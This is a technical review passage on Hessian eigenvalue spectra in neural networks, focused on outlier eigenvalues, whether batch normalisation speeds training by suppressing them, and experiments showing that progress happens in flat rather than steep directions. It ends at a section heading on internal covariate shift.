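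Class structure alone can create this pattern, without any hidden layers. Papyan proved it for a linear classifier on clusters of points with random noise around each centre. Suppose there are ten classes, the centres are ten noise widths from the origin, and the classifier spreads a probability of 0.1 over the nine wrong classes. His formula gives ten eigenvalues of about 1.02, another 80 of about 0.13, and a bulk at 0.02 or exactly zero. If the classifier becomes more confident and spreads only 0.01 over the wrong classes, the top ten fall to about 0.11. This agrees with the 2016 results of Sagun and colleagues, in which the outliers grew as the two clouds became harder to tell apart.

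The spectrum can also lack outliers even when the class structure is present. Papyan notes that it may not show a bulk and outliers if a layer has fewer features than there are classes. Outliers are also missing when the class means are small, because their eigenvalues then fall within the bulk. He therefore recommends measuring the class means directly in each layer, and calls the Hessian the most complicated object one could choose to study.

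Class means cannot fully explain the outliers, because outliers also appear in problems without classes. Arjevani trained a three-layer network to predict a single number from $d$ inputs and found that the number of outliers grows in proportion to $d$. He proposes symmetry as a more general cause. The trained network's setting is close to a more symmetric one, which can be reached, for instance, by removing the constant terms from the last layer. In the more symmetric setting, the Hessian's eigenvalues come in groups of identical values. Returning to the original setting breaks the symmetry slightly and splits each group into a cluster. With $k$ classes, a group of $k - 1$ equal eigenvalues splits into $k - 1$ outliers, which recovers the rule of roughly one per class. The symmetry also forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero. Arjevani works this out in detail for three-layer ReLU networks,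 but so far only sketches it for convolutional networks and transformers.

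## Batch normalisation and outlier eigenvalues

Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that the outliers in their VGG spectra lay much further from the bulk than those in their ResNet spectra, and they suspected that batch normalisation (BN) was the cause. This led them to hypothesise that outlier eigenvalues slow gradient descent and that BN speeds it up by suppressing them. In their preprint, they present this as a simple and clear answer to how BN works. In the abstract of the published conference version, they say only that their theory partially explains what they saw.

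### Removing and adding batch normalisation

The first evidence comes from ablations, experiments that add or remove one component of a network. The researchers trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with and without BN and compared their Hessian spectra after 48,000 steps. They divided each spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue so that both fitted on one plot. Without BN, the largest eigenvalues lay much further from the bulk of the spectrum. They found the same difference in a ResNet-18 at the end of ImageNet training and in an 11-layer VGG network after 5,058 steps on CIFAR-10. The difference also appeared at other points in training.

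Raw eigenvalues would be a poor basis for this comparison. Multiplying the weights of a batch-normalised layer by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it divides the layer's gradient by 10 and its second derivatives by 100. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used a ratio,

$$\zeta(t) = \frac{\lambda_1(t)}{\lambda_K(t)},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $t$ is the training step. Any factor common to all the eigenvalues cancels. If the spectrum has $K-1$ outliers, $\lambda_K$ is the first eigenvalue below them, and $\zeta$ is much larger than 1. In the ResNet-32, $\zeta$ was consistently higher without BN throughout training.

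The ratio can miss outliers if there are $K$ of them. In Papyan's linear classifier with ten classes, the ten outliers are equal, so $\lambda_1/\lambda_{10}$ is exactly 1, although they are almost eight times as large as the next group. $\zeta$ also cancels only a factor shared by all layers, so it can change while the network's output stays the same if the weights grow in one normalised layer but not another. Ghorbani and colleagues tried rescaling each weight matrix or filter separately, but some components of the gradient then became very large.

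Besides the outliers, removing BN also changes the size of the features and gradients in every layer, the noise each image receives from the rest of its batch, and the range of learning rates at which training is stable. Any of these changes could slow training by itself. The paper lists one learning-rate schedule for each architecture, and that schedule may suit the version with BN better.

Slow training could itself cause large outliers. After the same number of steps, the slower network has a higher loss, and less confident classifiers tend to have larger outliers. In Papyan's example, the outliers shrink ninefold as the classifier gains confidence, but their ratio to the next group of eigenvalues only changes from 7.7 to 8.4. At least in that example, the ratio depends much less on confidence than the raw eigenvalues do, so it is a safer way to compare the networks.

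### Slow progress in the flat directions

Ghorbani and colleagues propose two ways outliers could slow training. One is that the steepest direction limits the learning rate, so the flat directions converge slowly, as in a quadratic bowl.

This delay matters much only if the flat directions contribute substantially to the loss. In a converged ResNet-32 without BN, eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost 50% of the sum of the absolute values of all the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue in that interval is tiny, but there are hundreds of thousands of them. If the errors along all the eigenvectors were of similar size, about half the loss would therefore come from nearly flat directions.

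Nobody knows the errors in a real network, so that last condition is a guess. The 50% figure may also be too high. If it comes from the smoothed density, the smoothing adds to it, because a bell curve of width 0.003 gives even an exactly flat direction an average absolute eigenvalue of about 0.0025. Over 460,000 parameters that adds up to roughly 1,160, as much as ten outliers of 116 each.

It is also unclear how often the stability limit determines the learning rate that people use. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) describes runs of a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of batch sizes and learning rates. BN raised the largest stable learning rate, but at small batch sizes the best learning rate was far below it because gradient noise was the constraint. The stability limit mattered at large batch sizes.

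*Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization* (2019) gives more weight to stability. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the best learning rate was roughly half the predicted maximum, and half the maximum is also the best rate for the steepest direction of a quadratic. Ghorbani and colleagues used batches of 128 images on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet, so noise may have limited some of their runs too. Their argument about the learning rate is therefore strongest for training with large batches.

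### Gradient concentration

The other proposed cause is that outliers pull the gradient towards themselves. To study this, Ghorbani and colleagues used the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L_i\, \nabla L_i^\top,$$

where $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient from mini-batch $i$ and $N$ is the number of batches. Its eigenvalues show how the energy of the gradients, meaning their squared length, is spread over directions. After 9,000 steps of training a ResNet-32 without BN, almost 99% of the energy was in the top few eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. These directions nearly coincided with the outlier directions of the Hessian.

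They also projected the full gradient onto the top ten eigenvectors of the Hessian at many points in training. Without BN, almost all of the gradient's energy was in those ten of the 460,000 directions. With BN, the share was much smaller.

They argue that this concentration slows training. Almost none of the gradient points along the flat directions, yet much of the loss and most of the path to the optimum lie there. Each step therefore moves the weights mostly along the few steep directions and brings them hardly any closer to the optimum.

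A quadratic bowl with two directions reproduces these observations. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and the distances from the minimum along those directions are 1 and 10. Each direction then contributes 50 to the loss. The gradient is $(100, 10)$, so 99% of its squared length comes from the steep direction. The cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the straight path to the minimum is only 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment.

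One step with a learning rate of 0.01 removes all the error in the steep direction. The gradient then has no component in that direction, and the downhill direction points exactly at the minimum. Each further step still removes only 1% of the remaining error, because on a quadratic the error in each direction shrinks at its own rate, however the gradient's energy is distributed. The concentration of the gradient in steep directions is a sign that the curvatures differ widely, but it does not slow training any further.

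In real training, something has to keep the steep component of the gradient alive, or it would vanish after a few steps as it does in the bowl. Ghorbani and colleagues show that mini-batch noise can do this. In their model, each mini-batch has the same quadratic loss with its minimum shifted by a random amount $z$. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of $z$, and set the learning rate to a fixed fraction of $1/\lambda_1$. After many steps, the average squared length of a step along eigenvector $q_i$ is proportional to

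$$\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}\right)^2 q_i^\top S\, q_i.$$

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, steps along a direction with eigenvalue 100 have about 10,000 times as much energy as steps along one with eigenvalue 1. The factor is about a million if the noise covariance $S$ is proportional to the Hessian, and about 100 if it is proportional to the inverse Hessian. The structure of the noise therefore matters as much as the outlier eigenvalues.

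This result applies after training has stopped making progress, when the average step is zero and only random jitter remains. It explains why gradients concentrate in steep directions, but not why this would slow the descent. One plausible link is that jitter along the steep directions keeps the loss high, so practitioners have to lower the learning rate, which slows progress along the flat directions.

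Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the cosine between the gradient and the direction from the current weights to the optimum in a ResNet-32, using the weights at the end of training as a stand-in for the optimum. The two directions were almost perpendicular throughout training without BN, and significantly better aligned with it.

Using the final weights as the optimum somewhat inflates the alignment of both networks. The line to the final weights is the sum of all the remaining steps, and the current gradient contributes to the first of them. In plain gradient descent, the last step is therefore always perfectly aligned. The effect is weak earlier in training. With 10,000 equally long and unrelated steps to go, it would produce a cosine of about 0.01.

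A more serious problem is that the comparison uses a different endpoint for each network. The final weights of a slow run may be far from any optimum, so the cosine measures how well the gradient pointed towards the place where that run stopped. Ghorbani and colleagues did take the precaution of smoothing the training labels slightly, so that the loss has a minimum at finite weights.

BN showed better alignment despite another bias against it. In a normalised layer, the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights because changing their overall size does not change the loss. Any part of the path that only lengthens or shortens those weights therefore counts as misalignment.

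Even so, a small cosine is weak evidence that the gradient is useless. Two random directions in 460,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.0015, so a value near zero can still be many times better than chance. In the two-direction bowl, the cosine is 0.2, yet gradient descent works as well as the curvature allows. A more direct test is to remove the outlier component from every update and see whether learning gets worse.

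### Statistics from the whole dataset

To test whether BN speeds up training by suppressing outlier eigenvalues, Ghorbani and colleagues changed how BN works instead of removing it. Ioffe and Szegedy had observed that training becomes slow and unstable if BN uses the mean and variance of the full dataset rather than those of the current mini-batch. If the hypothesis is right, the Hessian should still have outliers when a network is trained with this slower version.

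A ResNet-32 was trained on CIFAR-10 twice, once with batch normalisation using full-dataset statistics and once with mini-batch statistics. After 6,000 steps, the Hessian had strong outlier eigenvalues in the full-dataset network but not in the mini-batch one. This difference lasted for the rest of training, and the network with outliers trained much more slowly.

Throughout, the two networks had roughly the same largest eigenvalue, and their weights were of similar size. $\lambda_1$ alone would therefore imply the same learning-rate limit for both networks and could not explain their different speeds. The networks differed in the size of $\lambda_1$ relative to the other eigenvalues. If two spectra have the same top eigenvalue and only one has outliers, the one without outliers must have higher eigenvalues just below the top. In this experiment, then, mini-batch BN narrowed the gap in curvature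 between the steepest direction and the ones below it, without making the steepest direction flatter.

The learning rates used in the run weaken this evidence considerably. With full-dataset statistics, the researchers had to divide the learning rate by 100 and spend at least 400 steps with it set to zero so that the means and variances could settle. They report no such cut for the mini-batch network. Dividing the learning rate by 100 usually makes training slow, with or without outliers.

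The need for such small steps is also hard to explain under the hypothesis. On a quadratic, equal $\lambda_1$ allows equal learning rates, so sharpness cannot explain why one network needed steps a hundred times smaller. The waiting period suggests that the means and variances were running averages. If so, they lagged behind the weights, and large steps may have made them too inaccurate for stable training. Inception V3 was even harder to train this way, and Ghorbani and colleagues succeeded only with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

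### Subtracting the feature mean

The ablations do not show why BN would affect outliers. Papyan gives a reason based on his analysis of class means, in which each outlier grows with the lengths of a class's average feature vector and average error. The features of different classes usually share a large component, the mean over all images. BN subtracts this mean, so the class averages become much shorter and the outliers shrink towards the bulk.

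For example, suppose the common mean has length 10 and each class average departs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 2. The squared length of a class average is then 104 before BN and 4 after it. If everything else, including the errors, stays the same, the outlier shrinks by a factor of 26. Papyan stresses that BN shrinks the outliers without removing their cause, the differences between the class averages, which the classifier needs to tell the classes apart.

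Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Order and Chaos* using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK is a matrix with one row and one column per training example. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output for two examples, so the entry measures how much a step that changes one output also changes the other. For a squared-error loss, the NTK has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian, up to a constant factor.

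If the gradients of all examples are nearly identical, every entry of the NTK is close to the same constant $c$. With $N$ examples, the matrix then has one large eigenvalue of about $cN$, and all the others are small. The large one corresponds to shifting every output by the same amount. Gradient descent learns this common shift quickly but learns the differences between examples slowly.

Jacot and colleagues prove that a single BN layer after the last hidden layer's activation function almost eliminates the source of this eigenvalue. The only remaining contribution comes from the bias (the constant added to the output), which they gave a small weight. The proof depends on the BN layer's position, and they note that networks usually apply BN before the activation function.

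The position of batch normalisation matters because ReLU, the usual activation function, makes every feature non-negative and so brings back a positive mean. If a feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its mean after ReLU is 0.40 and its mean square is 0.5, so the squared mean makes up about a third of the mean square. In a standard network, the inputs to the next layer's weights are therefore only partly centred.

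Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) separated recentring from rescaling in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*. They studied fully connected networks with random weights and a squared-error loss, using the Fisher matrix, which here is the Gauss-Newton term. Its largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the network's width $M$. The corresponding eigenvectors are the average gradients of the outputs, so subtracting the mean output should remove them.

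They proved that if the number of examples grows in proportion to the width $M$, subtracting the mean of each output reduces the growth of the largest eigenvalue from order $M$ to at most order $\sqrt{M}$. In their simulations of three-layer networks, the largest eigenvalue stopped growing with the width. Rescaling by the variance was unnecessary for this.

However, the benefit came from normalising the final outputs, which standard classifiers don't do. In many of the settings Karakida and colleagues analysed, BN in the middle layers could not remove the growth. Their theory, like the NTK result, concerns networks with random weights, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues measured trained ones. Both theoretical results support mean subtraction as a cause of smaller outliers, but neither covers the networks in the ablations.

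Measurements on trained networks agree with the general idea. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) examines the matrix of average products between pairs of inputs to a layer. Without BN, one large eigenvalue usually dominates this matrix because the inputs have a large mean. With BN, no single eigenvalue dominates, but a few large ones remain. The outliers in the Hessian also become less distinct but do not vanish.

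### A conflict between the explanation and the test

The mean-subtraction explanation does not fit easily with the full-dataset experiment. BN with full-dataset statistics also subtracts a mean, and if those statistics are accurate, it should centre the features at least as well as BN with noisy mini-batch statistics. Yet the network using full-dataset statistics was the one with the outliers.

The same difficulty affects *Preconditioning for Accelerated Gradient Descent Optimization and Regularization* (2024), which argues that BN improves the conditioning of the Hessian for the same reason that recentring and rescaling the inputs does. Its derivation treats the mean and variance as constants. That is close to the full-dataset experiment, where the conditioning was worse.

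Mini-batch BN also changes the gradient on its way back through the network. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) gives the exact formula. Let $r_j$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the BN layer's output for example $j$. The slope with respect to the layer's input is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left(r_j - \bar r - \hat x_j\, \overline{r\hat x}\right),$$

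where a bar denotes the average over the batch, $\hat x_j$ is the normalised value, and $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are the learned scale and the batch's standard deviation. If BN treats the mean and variance as constants, the last two terms disappear and the slope is simply $\gamma r_j/\sigma$.

Suppose all four examples in a batch have $r_j = 1$, so the loss would fall if the feature decreased equally for all of them. Mini-batch BN passes back a gradient of zero because it cancels any common shift. With constant statistics, each example passes back $\gamma/\sigma$. If $r_j$ is 1 for the first example in the batch 2, 4, 6, 8 and 0 for the others, mini-batch BN passes back 0.3, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 times $\gamma/\sigma$, so the error for one example affects the gradients of all four.

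Mini-batch BN thus removes the average error as well as the average feature. Outliers depend on both in Papyan's formula, which could explain why they returned when the statistics came from the whole dataset. This is a conjecture, because Ghorbani and colleagues did not measure the means of the features or the errors. The outliers could also have returned because lagging statistics left the features poorly centred, or because the learning rate was much smaller.

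### Later measurements

Replications support the main observation, with qualifications. *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) compares several normalisation methods in a 26-layer residual-style network without shortcut connections, trained on CIFAR-10 at a single learning rate. At the start of training, the spectrum with BN was wider than the others. After 50 steps it had no outliers and no large negative eigenvalues. Most of the other methods had a similar effect, so suppressing outliers is not unique to BN. The effect can also depend on network depth. Yao and colleagues found that removing BN made a ResNet-32 sharper but a ResNet-20 flatter.

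A network with BN can still have outlier eigenvalues. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports the top ten eigenvalues of a trained ResNet-50, a design that normally contains BN. Eight of them, from 828.6 down to 20.5, were at least a thousand times the median bulk eigenvalue. The paper has no matching BN-free network for comparison, so the outliers might have been larger without BN.

These two measurements used few images, 512 for the 26-layer network and 128 for the ResNet-50. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) shows that, for a 110-layer residual network, the spectrum computed from 128 images is much broader than the one from the full training set. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this problem by using the whole dataset.

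The result also depends on whether BN uses mini-batch statistics or fixed averages during the measurement. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, measured wide residual networks on CIFAR-100 both ways, with the fixed averages being those used after training. For a network trained without a penalty on large weights, switching to the fixed averages reduced the Frobenius norm, which combines the squares of all the eigenvalues, from $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $9.8 \times 10^{-12}$. For one trained with the penalty, it fell only by about half. Each network's weights were the same in both measurements, so a claim about the curvature of a BN network needs to specify which statistics were used. Ghorbani and colleagues used mini-batch statistics over fixed batches, which matches the loss minimised in training.

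### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The most serious challenge to the hypothesis is that BN may improve the spectrum only because it allows larger learning rates. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with BN at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Without BN, the same network diverged at a learning rate of 1. They mostly measured the covariance of the mini-batch gradients, on the grounds that its largest eigenvalues closely follow those of the Hessian.

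They then compared the network with BN at a learning rate of 0.001 with the one without BN at 0.01:

| Quantity | With BN, rate 0.001 | Without BN, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gradient energy in the top five directions | 28% to 53% | 25% to 84% |
| Peak value of the largest covariance eigenvalue | 12.05 | 3.30 |
| Peak ratio of smallest nonzero to largest eigenvalue | 0.343 | 0.24 |

The shares in the first row follow from the ratios of gradient lengths that Jastrzębski and colleagues report. They conclude that BN improves conditioning only together with a high learning rate, but their numbers are less clear-cut. At the low learning rate, BN came with a much larger top eigenvalue, but the ratio of the smallest to the largest was somewhat better than without BN, and the gradient was never as concentrated. The two runs also used different learning rates, so the comparison does not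 isolate the effect of BN.

The full-dataset experiment used a learning rate 100 times lower, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found more outliers at a lower learning rate in the small network without BN. The outliers that Ghorbani and colleagues saw with full-dataset statistics could therefore come from the smaller steps. However, when Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the learning rate at step 40,000 of an ordinary ResNet-32 run, the large eigenvalues shrank. A cut late in training may well act differently from a low rate at the start. Training the mini-batch network at the same reduced rate from the beginning, and comparing the two spectra at equal loss, would separate the effect of the statistics from that of the step size.

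## Whether learning happens in the steepest directions

Ghorbani and colleagues took the concentrated gradient of networks without BN as a sign of wasted effort. Shortly before, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) had described the same concentration in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, but suggested that learning itself may take place in the few steepest directions.

### The tiny-subspace claim

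The dominant subspace is the span of the top $k$ Hessian eigenvectors, where $k$ is the number of classes, and the bulk subspace contains the remaining directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the dominant subspace's share of the gradient's squared length. They trained with mini-batches but computed the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set.

The main runs used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, the share of the gradient's energy in the steepest directions started small and soon rose close to 100%. In the MNIST network, the 20 steepest directions held 20% of the energy before training and 94% after 50 steps, when the top ten alone held 93%.

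The dominant subspace also changed little after about 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The span of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. When the researchers relabelled the MNIST digits as even or odd, only two large eigenvalues remained, so the size of the subspace depends on the labels and not on the ten kinds of digit in the images.

For a wider range of networks, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient $g$ and the product $Hg$, which takes less computation, and averaged it over the last 1,000 steps of each run.

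| Data | Network or change | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No hidden layers | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, batches of 256 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained with Adam | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, with dropout, BN and an extra layer | 0.93 |
| Noisy sine curve | Fully connected, predicting a number | 0.99 |

These cosines are hard to convert into shares of the gradient in the dominant subspace. If the top eigenvalues were all equal and the rest zero, the cosine would be the square root of the share, so 0.93 would mean 86%. If the top eigenvalues differ, the cosine can be about 0.87 even when the whole gradient lies in the dominant subspace. A gradient along a single bulk eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue would have a cosine of 1. Direct measurements of the share are therefore better evidence. Gur-Ari and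 colleagues plot them for many of these runs, but not for the one with BN.

They based their inference about learning on a calculation. To leading order, a gradient step lowers the loss by $\eta\|g\|^2$. If nearly all of $\|g\|^2$ lies in the dominant subspace, a step that uses only that part of the gradient should lower the loss by nearly as much. They stated that this holds only if the linear approximation does. They had not trained a network with such steps, and warned that doing so might change the spectrum or cause the dominant subspace to move.

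### A large gradient that cancels itself

The linear approximation is least accurate in the steepest directions. On a quadratic, a step along eigenvector $i$ with gradient component $g_i$ lowers the loss by

$$\eta g_i^2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\lambda_i\right).$$

The factor in brackets is close to 1 in flat directions and falls to zero when $\lambda_i$ reaches the stability threshold, $2/\eta$. A direction at the threshold can therefore contain almost all of the gradient and contribute nothing to the decrease in loss.

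Take the bowl $L = \frac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$ with a learning rate of 0.02, which puts the steep direction exactly at the threshold. Each step flips the sign of $x$ and multiplies $y$ by 0.98. Starting from $x = 0.1$ and $y = 1$, gradient descent gives:

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Steep share of gradient energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 99.0% | 1.000 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.98 | 99.0% | 0.980 |
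| 2 | 0.1 | 0.960 | 99.1% | 0.961 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 99.98% | 0.509 |

The steep component of the gradient is ten times as long as the flat one at the start and 75 times as long at the end. But the steep component of the steps only moves the weights back and forth by 0.2, so the whole fall in the loss comes from the flat direction. Keeping only the steep component of every step would leave the loss at 1, while removing it would still bring the loss down to 0.509 after 100 steps. The leading-order formula predicts that the first step lowers the loss by 2.02, which is more than the entire loss, but the curvature cancels all but 0.02 of that.

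### Training with projected steps

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the experiment that Gur-Ari and colleagues had left undone. They trained with ordinary SGD until the gradient had settled in the dominant subspace, then switched to one of two modified optimisers. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each mini-batch step that lies inside that subspace, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the part outside it. Both recompute the subspace at every step.

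The three main networks were small, and all used a squared-error loss, batches of 50 and a constant learning rate:

- a three-layer fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images
- a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images
- a two-layer transformer that sorted 1,000 sentences into two classes by sentiment

The switch happened when a running average of the alignment passed 0.95. Song and colleagues define alignment as a ratio of lengths, so 0.95 corresponds to about 90% of the gradient's squared length.

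In all three networks, the training loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD and eventually rose slowly. Under Bulk-SGD it fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, although each step had lost most of its length. The weights stayed close to the switching point under Dom-SGD, but under Bulk-SGD they moved away from it about as fast as under SGD. At the switch, the convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy and the transformer 69%, so neither was close to finishing training.

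Dom-SGD also failed with a cross-entropy loss, and in an 11-layer VGG and an 8-layer ResNet on the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Song and colleagues compare only SGD and Dom-SGD in those runs, so the evidence that bulk steps are enough comes from smaller networks. In one of those smaller runs, on the full MNIST dataset, Bulk-SGD also matched SGD's test accuracy.

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training in which several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. Keeping only the dominant part of the averaged movement could not sustain training, and the bulk part produced most of the progress.

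### Noise and overshooting

Song and colleagues found different causes at small and large learning rates for why the gradient keeps pointing in directions that bring no progress.

At small learning rates, mini-batch noise causes the gradient's alignment with the steepest directions, as in the model of Ghorbani and colleagues. Switching the MNIST network from mini-batches to full-batch gradient descent after 20,000 steps quickly dropped the alignment from near 1 to near 0, while the loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly. Switching the other way restored the alignment just as quickly. Adding random noise to full-batch steps also raised it, as did using smaller batches. But the loss curves were similar for batches of 50 to 5,000 images, and the weights followed nearly the same path with and without noise.

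Their toy model has the loss $L = \frac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$ and a learning rate of 0.0001. Each step uses the gradient of either $L + 100xy$ or $L - 100xy$, chosen at random, so the average gradient is that of $L$. A step multiplies $x$ by 0.9 and then adds $+0.01y$ or $-0.01y$. Full-batch descent has no random term, so $x$ soon shrinks to almost zero and the gradient points along the flat direction, $y$. With the noise, $x$ keeps fluctuating around zero with a typical size of $0.023|y|$. Because the curvature along $x$ is 1000, this small displacement produces a gradient component 23 times as long as the one along $y$, and the $x$ component accounts for 99.8% of the gradient's squared length.

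Over 1,000 noisy steps starting near $y = 1$, the weights travel a total distance of about 9.5 along the steep direction and typically end up about 0.03 from where they began. Along the flat direction, $y$ falls from 1 to about 0.905, which accounts for the lasting progress. A steep step lowers the expected loss only when $|x|$ is larger than its typical size, and over many steps these decreases and the increases from other steep steps balance. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) generalises this kind of calculation, giving separate conditions on the learning rate under which a dominant or a bulk step lowers the expected loss.

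At large learning rates, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even without noise. With full batches and a learning rate of 0.1, the sharpness of the MNIST network rose to about 20, the stability threshold, and the gradient aligned with the dominant subspace. Overshooting causes this alignment, as in the bowl at a learning rate of 0.02, although in a network the changing curvature limits the oscillation. The loss again fell just as much when the dominant part of each step was removed, and it stopped falling when only that part was kept.

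Song and colleagues picture the loss as a narrow valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently down. Noise or overshooting pushes the weights up the walls, so the gradient points mostly across the valley, but training makes progress by moving along the floor.

Momentum can be used to test this picture, because at $\beta = 0.9$ it amplifies a steady gradient tenfold but not one that keeps changing sign. Song and colleagues measured how far full-batch training moved the weights per unit of gradient in each subspace, averaged over 1,000 steps. For plain gradient descent, this ratio is the learning rate. In the MNIST network, with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum raised the ratio to 0.1005 in the bulk subspace and cut it to 0.0012 in the dominant one. The almost exactly tenfold increase in the bulk subspace implies that the gradient there was steady. Adam without momentum also had a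 higher ratio in the bulk subspace than in the dominant one, by a factor of 14 in the transformer but only 1.2 in the MNIST network.

### Training without the steep directions

The steepest directions limit the learning rate, so if the dominant part of each step is useless, removing it might allow a larger rate. Zakarin and Singh (2025) tested this on small networks in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*. After 6,000 steps of SGD on 5,000 MNIST images, they switched to Bulk-SGD, which removes the dominant part, and raised the learning rate. The loss at first fell faster than under SGD at the same rate, but later became unstable.

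The instability came from rising curvature. Under SGD the largest eigenvalues levelled off, whereas under Bulk-SGD they kept growing, and so did the length of the gradient. Song and colleagues had similarly found that Dom-SGD lowered the sharpness, Bulk-SGD raised it faster than SGD did, and removing the dominant part from full-batch steps pushed the sharpness above the stability threshold. The oscillation therefore steers the weights towards flatter regions.

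Bulk-SGD can reduce test accuracy when it is used from the first step. Zakarin and Singh trained a fully connected network this way on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing the ten steepest directions from the updates and estimating the Hessian from 200, 500 or 5,000 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy was 38.6% to 39.0%, compared with 39.7% for SGD. At 0.05 and 0.1, it ranged from 29.0% to 40.0%, while SGD reached 39.7% and 40.8%.

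Steep directions also matter at the start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD was slower during this phase. The same happens in the first few steps on a quadratic bowl.

*BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts of each step separately instead of removing one. Scaling the dominant part affected the stability of training but had little effect on its speed, while scaling the bulk part changed the speed markedly.

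### Choosing directions by gradient energy

These experiments leave open whether training needs the whole bulk or only a few of its directions. In *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, AliAhmad and Shukla (2026) studied networks that learn a function satisfying a given differential equation. At every step, they ranked eigenvectors by their share of the gradient's energy, regardless of curvature, and kept the smallest set that held a chosen fraction of it, such as 95%.

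For a wave equation and a network with 1,981 parameters, this worked about as well as full gradient descent, as long as each step used a line search, which adjusts the step length until the loss falls far enough. The error in the solution was 18% to 19% when the steps kept 95% of the energy, and about 16% with the full gradient. The selected eigenvectors came from both ends of the spectrum, so ranking by curvature would have missed some of them.

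At a fixed learning rate, the method failed after the loss spiked near step 5,000. The steepest eigenvector alone then held enough energy to meet the 95% target, and training made little further progress. In a longer test on a 921-parameter network, runs that kept up to 99.99% of the energy stalled. Only runs that kept at least 99.999% followed the full run, and they needed 400 to 700 directions during most of training.

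In the bowl at a learning rate of 0.02, the steep direction already holds 99% of the gradient energy at the start, so a 95% or 99% target selects that direction alone and discards the only one that makes progress. A line search prevents this by rejecting steps that overshoot. Gradient energy is therefore a useful guide to where to move only while the steep directions are not oscillating.

Even with a line search, training in a small subspace can be slow. AliAhmad and Shukla also restricted Gauss-Newton steps, which rescale the gradient by the inverse of the Gauss-Newton term, to a small subspace on another equation. A median of 10 to 16 directions was enough for a solution of similar accuracy, but the restricted runs took 1,300 to 2,580 steps to reach a training loss that the full method reached in 50 to 70. They rebuilt the subspace at every step, so the result does not show that training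 stays in one small, fixed subspace. They ran each setting only once.

### What remains of the argument about batch normalisation

The projected-step experiments support half of the argument that Ghorbani and colleagues built on gradient concentration, namely that most of the gradient's energy can lie in a few steep directions while progress depends on the flat ones. The experiments also rule out the stronger reading of the tiny-subspace claim, that learning happens in those steep directions, at least for these small networks after the first few dozen steps.

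The other half of the claim, that concentration itself slows training, fails in these small networks as it did on a quadratic. If the steep part of the gradient slowed training directly, Bulk-SGD should have been faster than SGD at the same learning rate, but in the main runs of Song and colleagues it was about equally fast. Batch size changed the alignment greatly but barely changed the loss curve. A smaller share of the gradient in the steepest directions of a network with BN is therefore weak evidence that BN speeds up training by spreading the gradient. It could equally mean that BN reduces the noise along steep directions or keeps the sharpness further below the threshold.

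BN does not always remove the concentration either. The convolutional network with BN in the 2018 experiments had a mean cosine of 0.93, though that run also added dropout and an extra layer, and the cosine measures concentration only indirectly.

Outliers can still slow training by limiting the learning rate. The brief speedup that Zakarin and Singh obtained with larger bulk steps fits this explanation. Song and colleagues do not mention BN in describing their networks, which leaves unclear whether the explanation also accounts for BN. One could test this directly by running SGD and Bulk-SGD on the same network with and without BN, over a range of learning rates. If BN works by raising the learning-rate limit, its advantage should shrink when all the runs use the same small learning rate.

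## Whether batch normalisation makes the loss smoother

BN could raise the learning-rate limit by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient changes less over each step. Many researchers hold this view, which became popular as a replacement for internal covariate shift, the explanation Ioffe and Szegedy gave in 2015.

### Internal covariate shift

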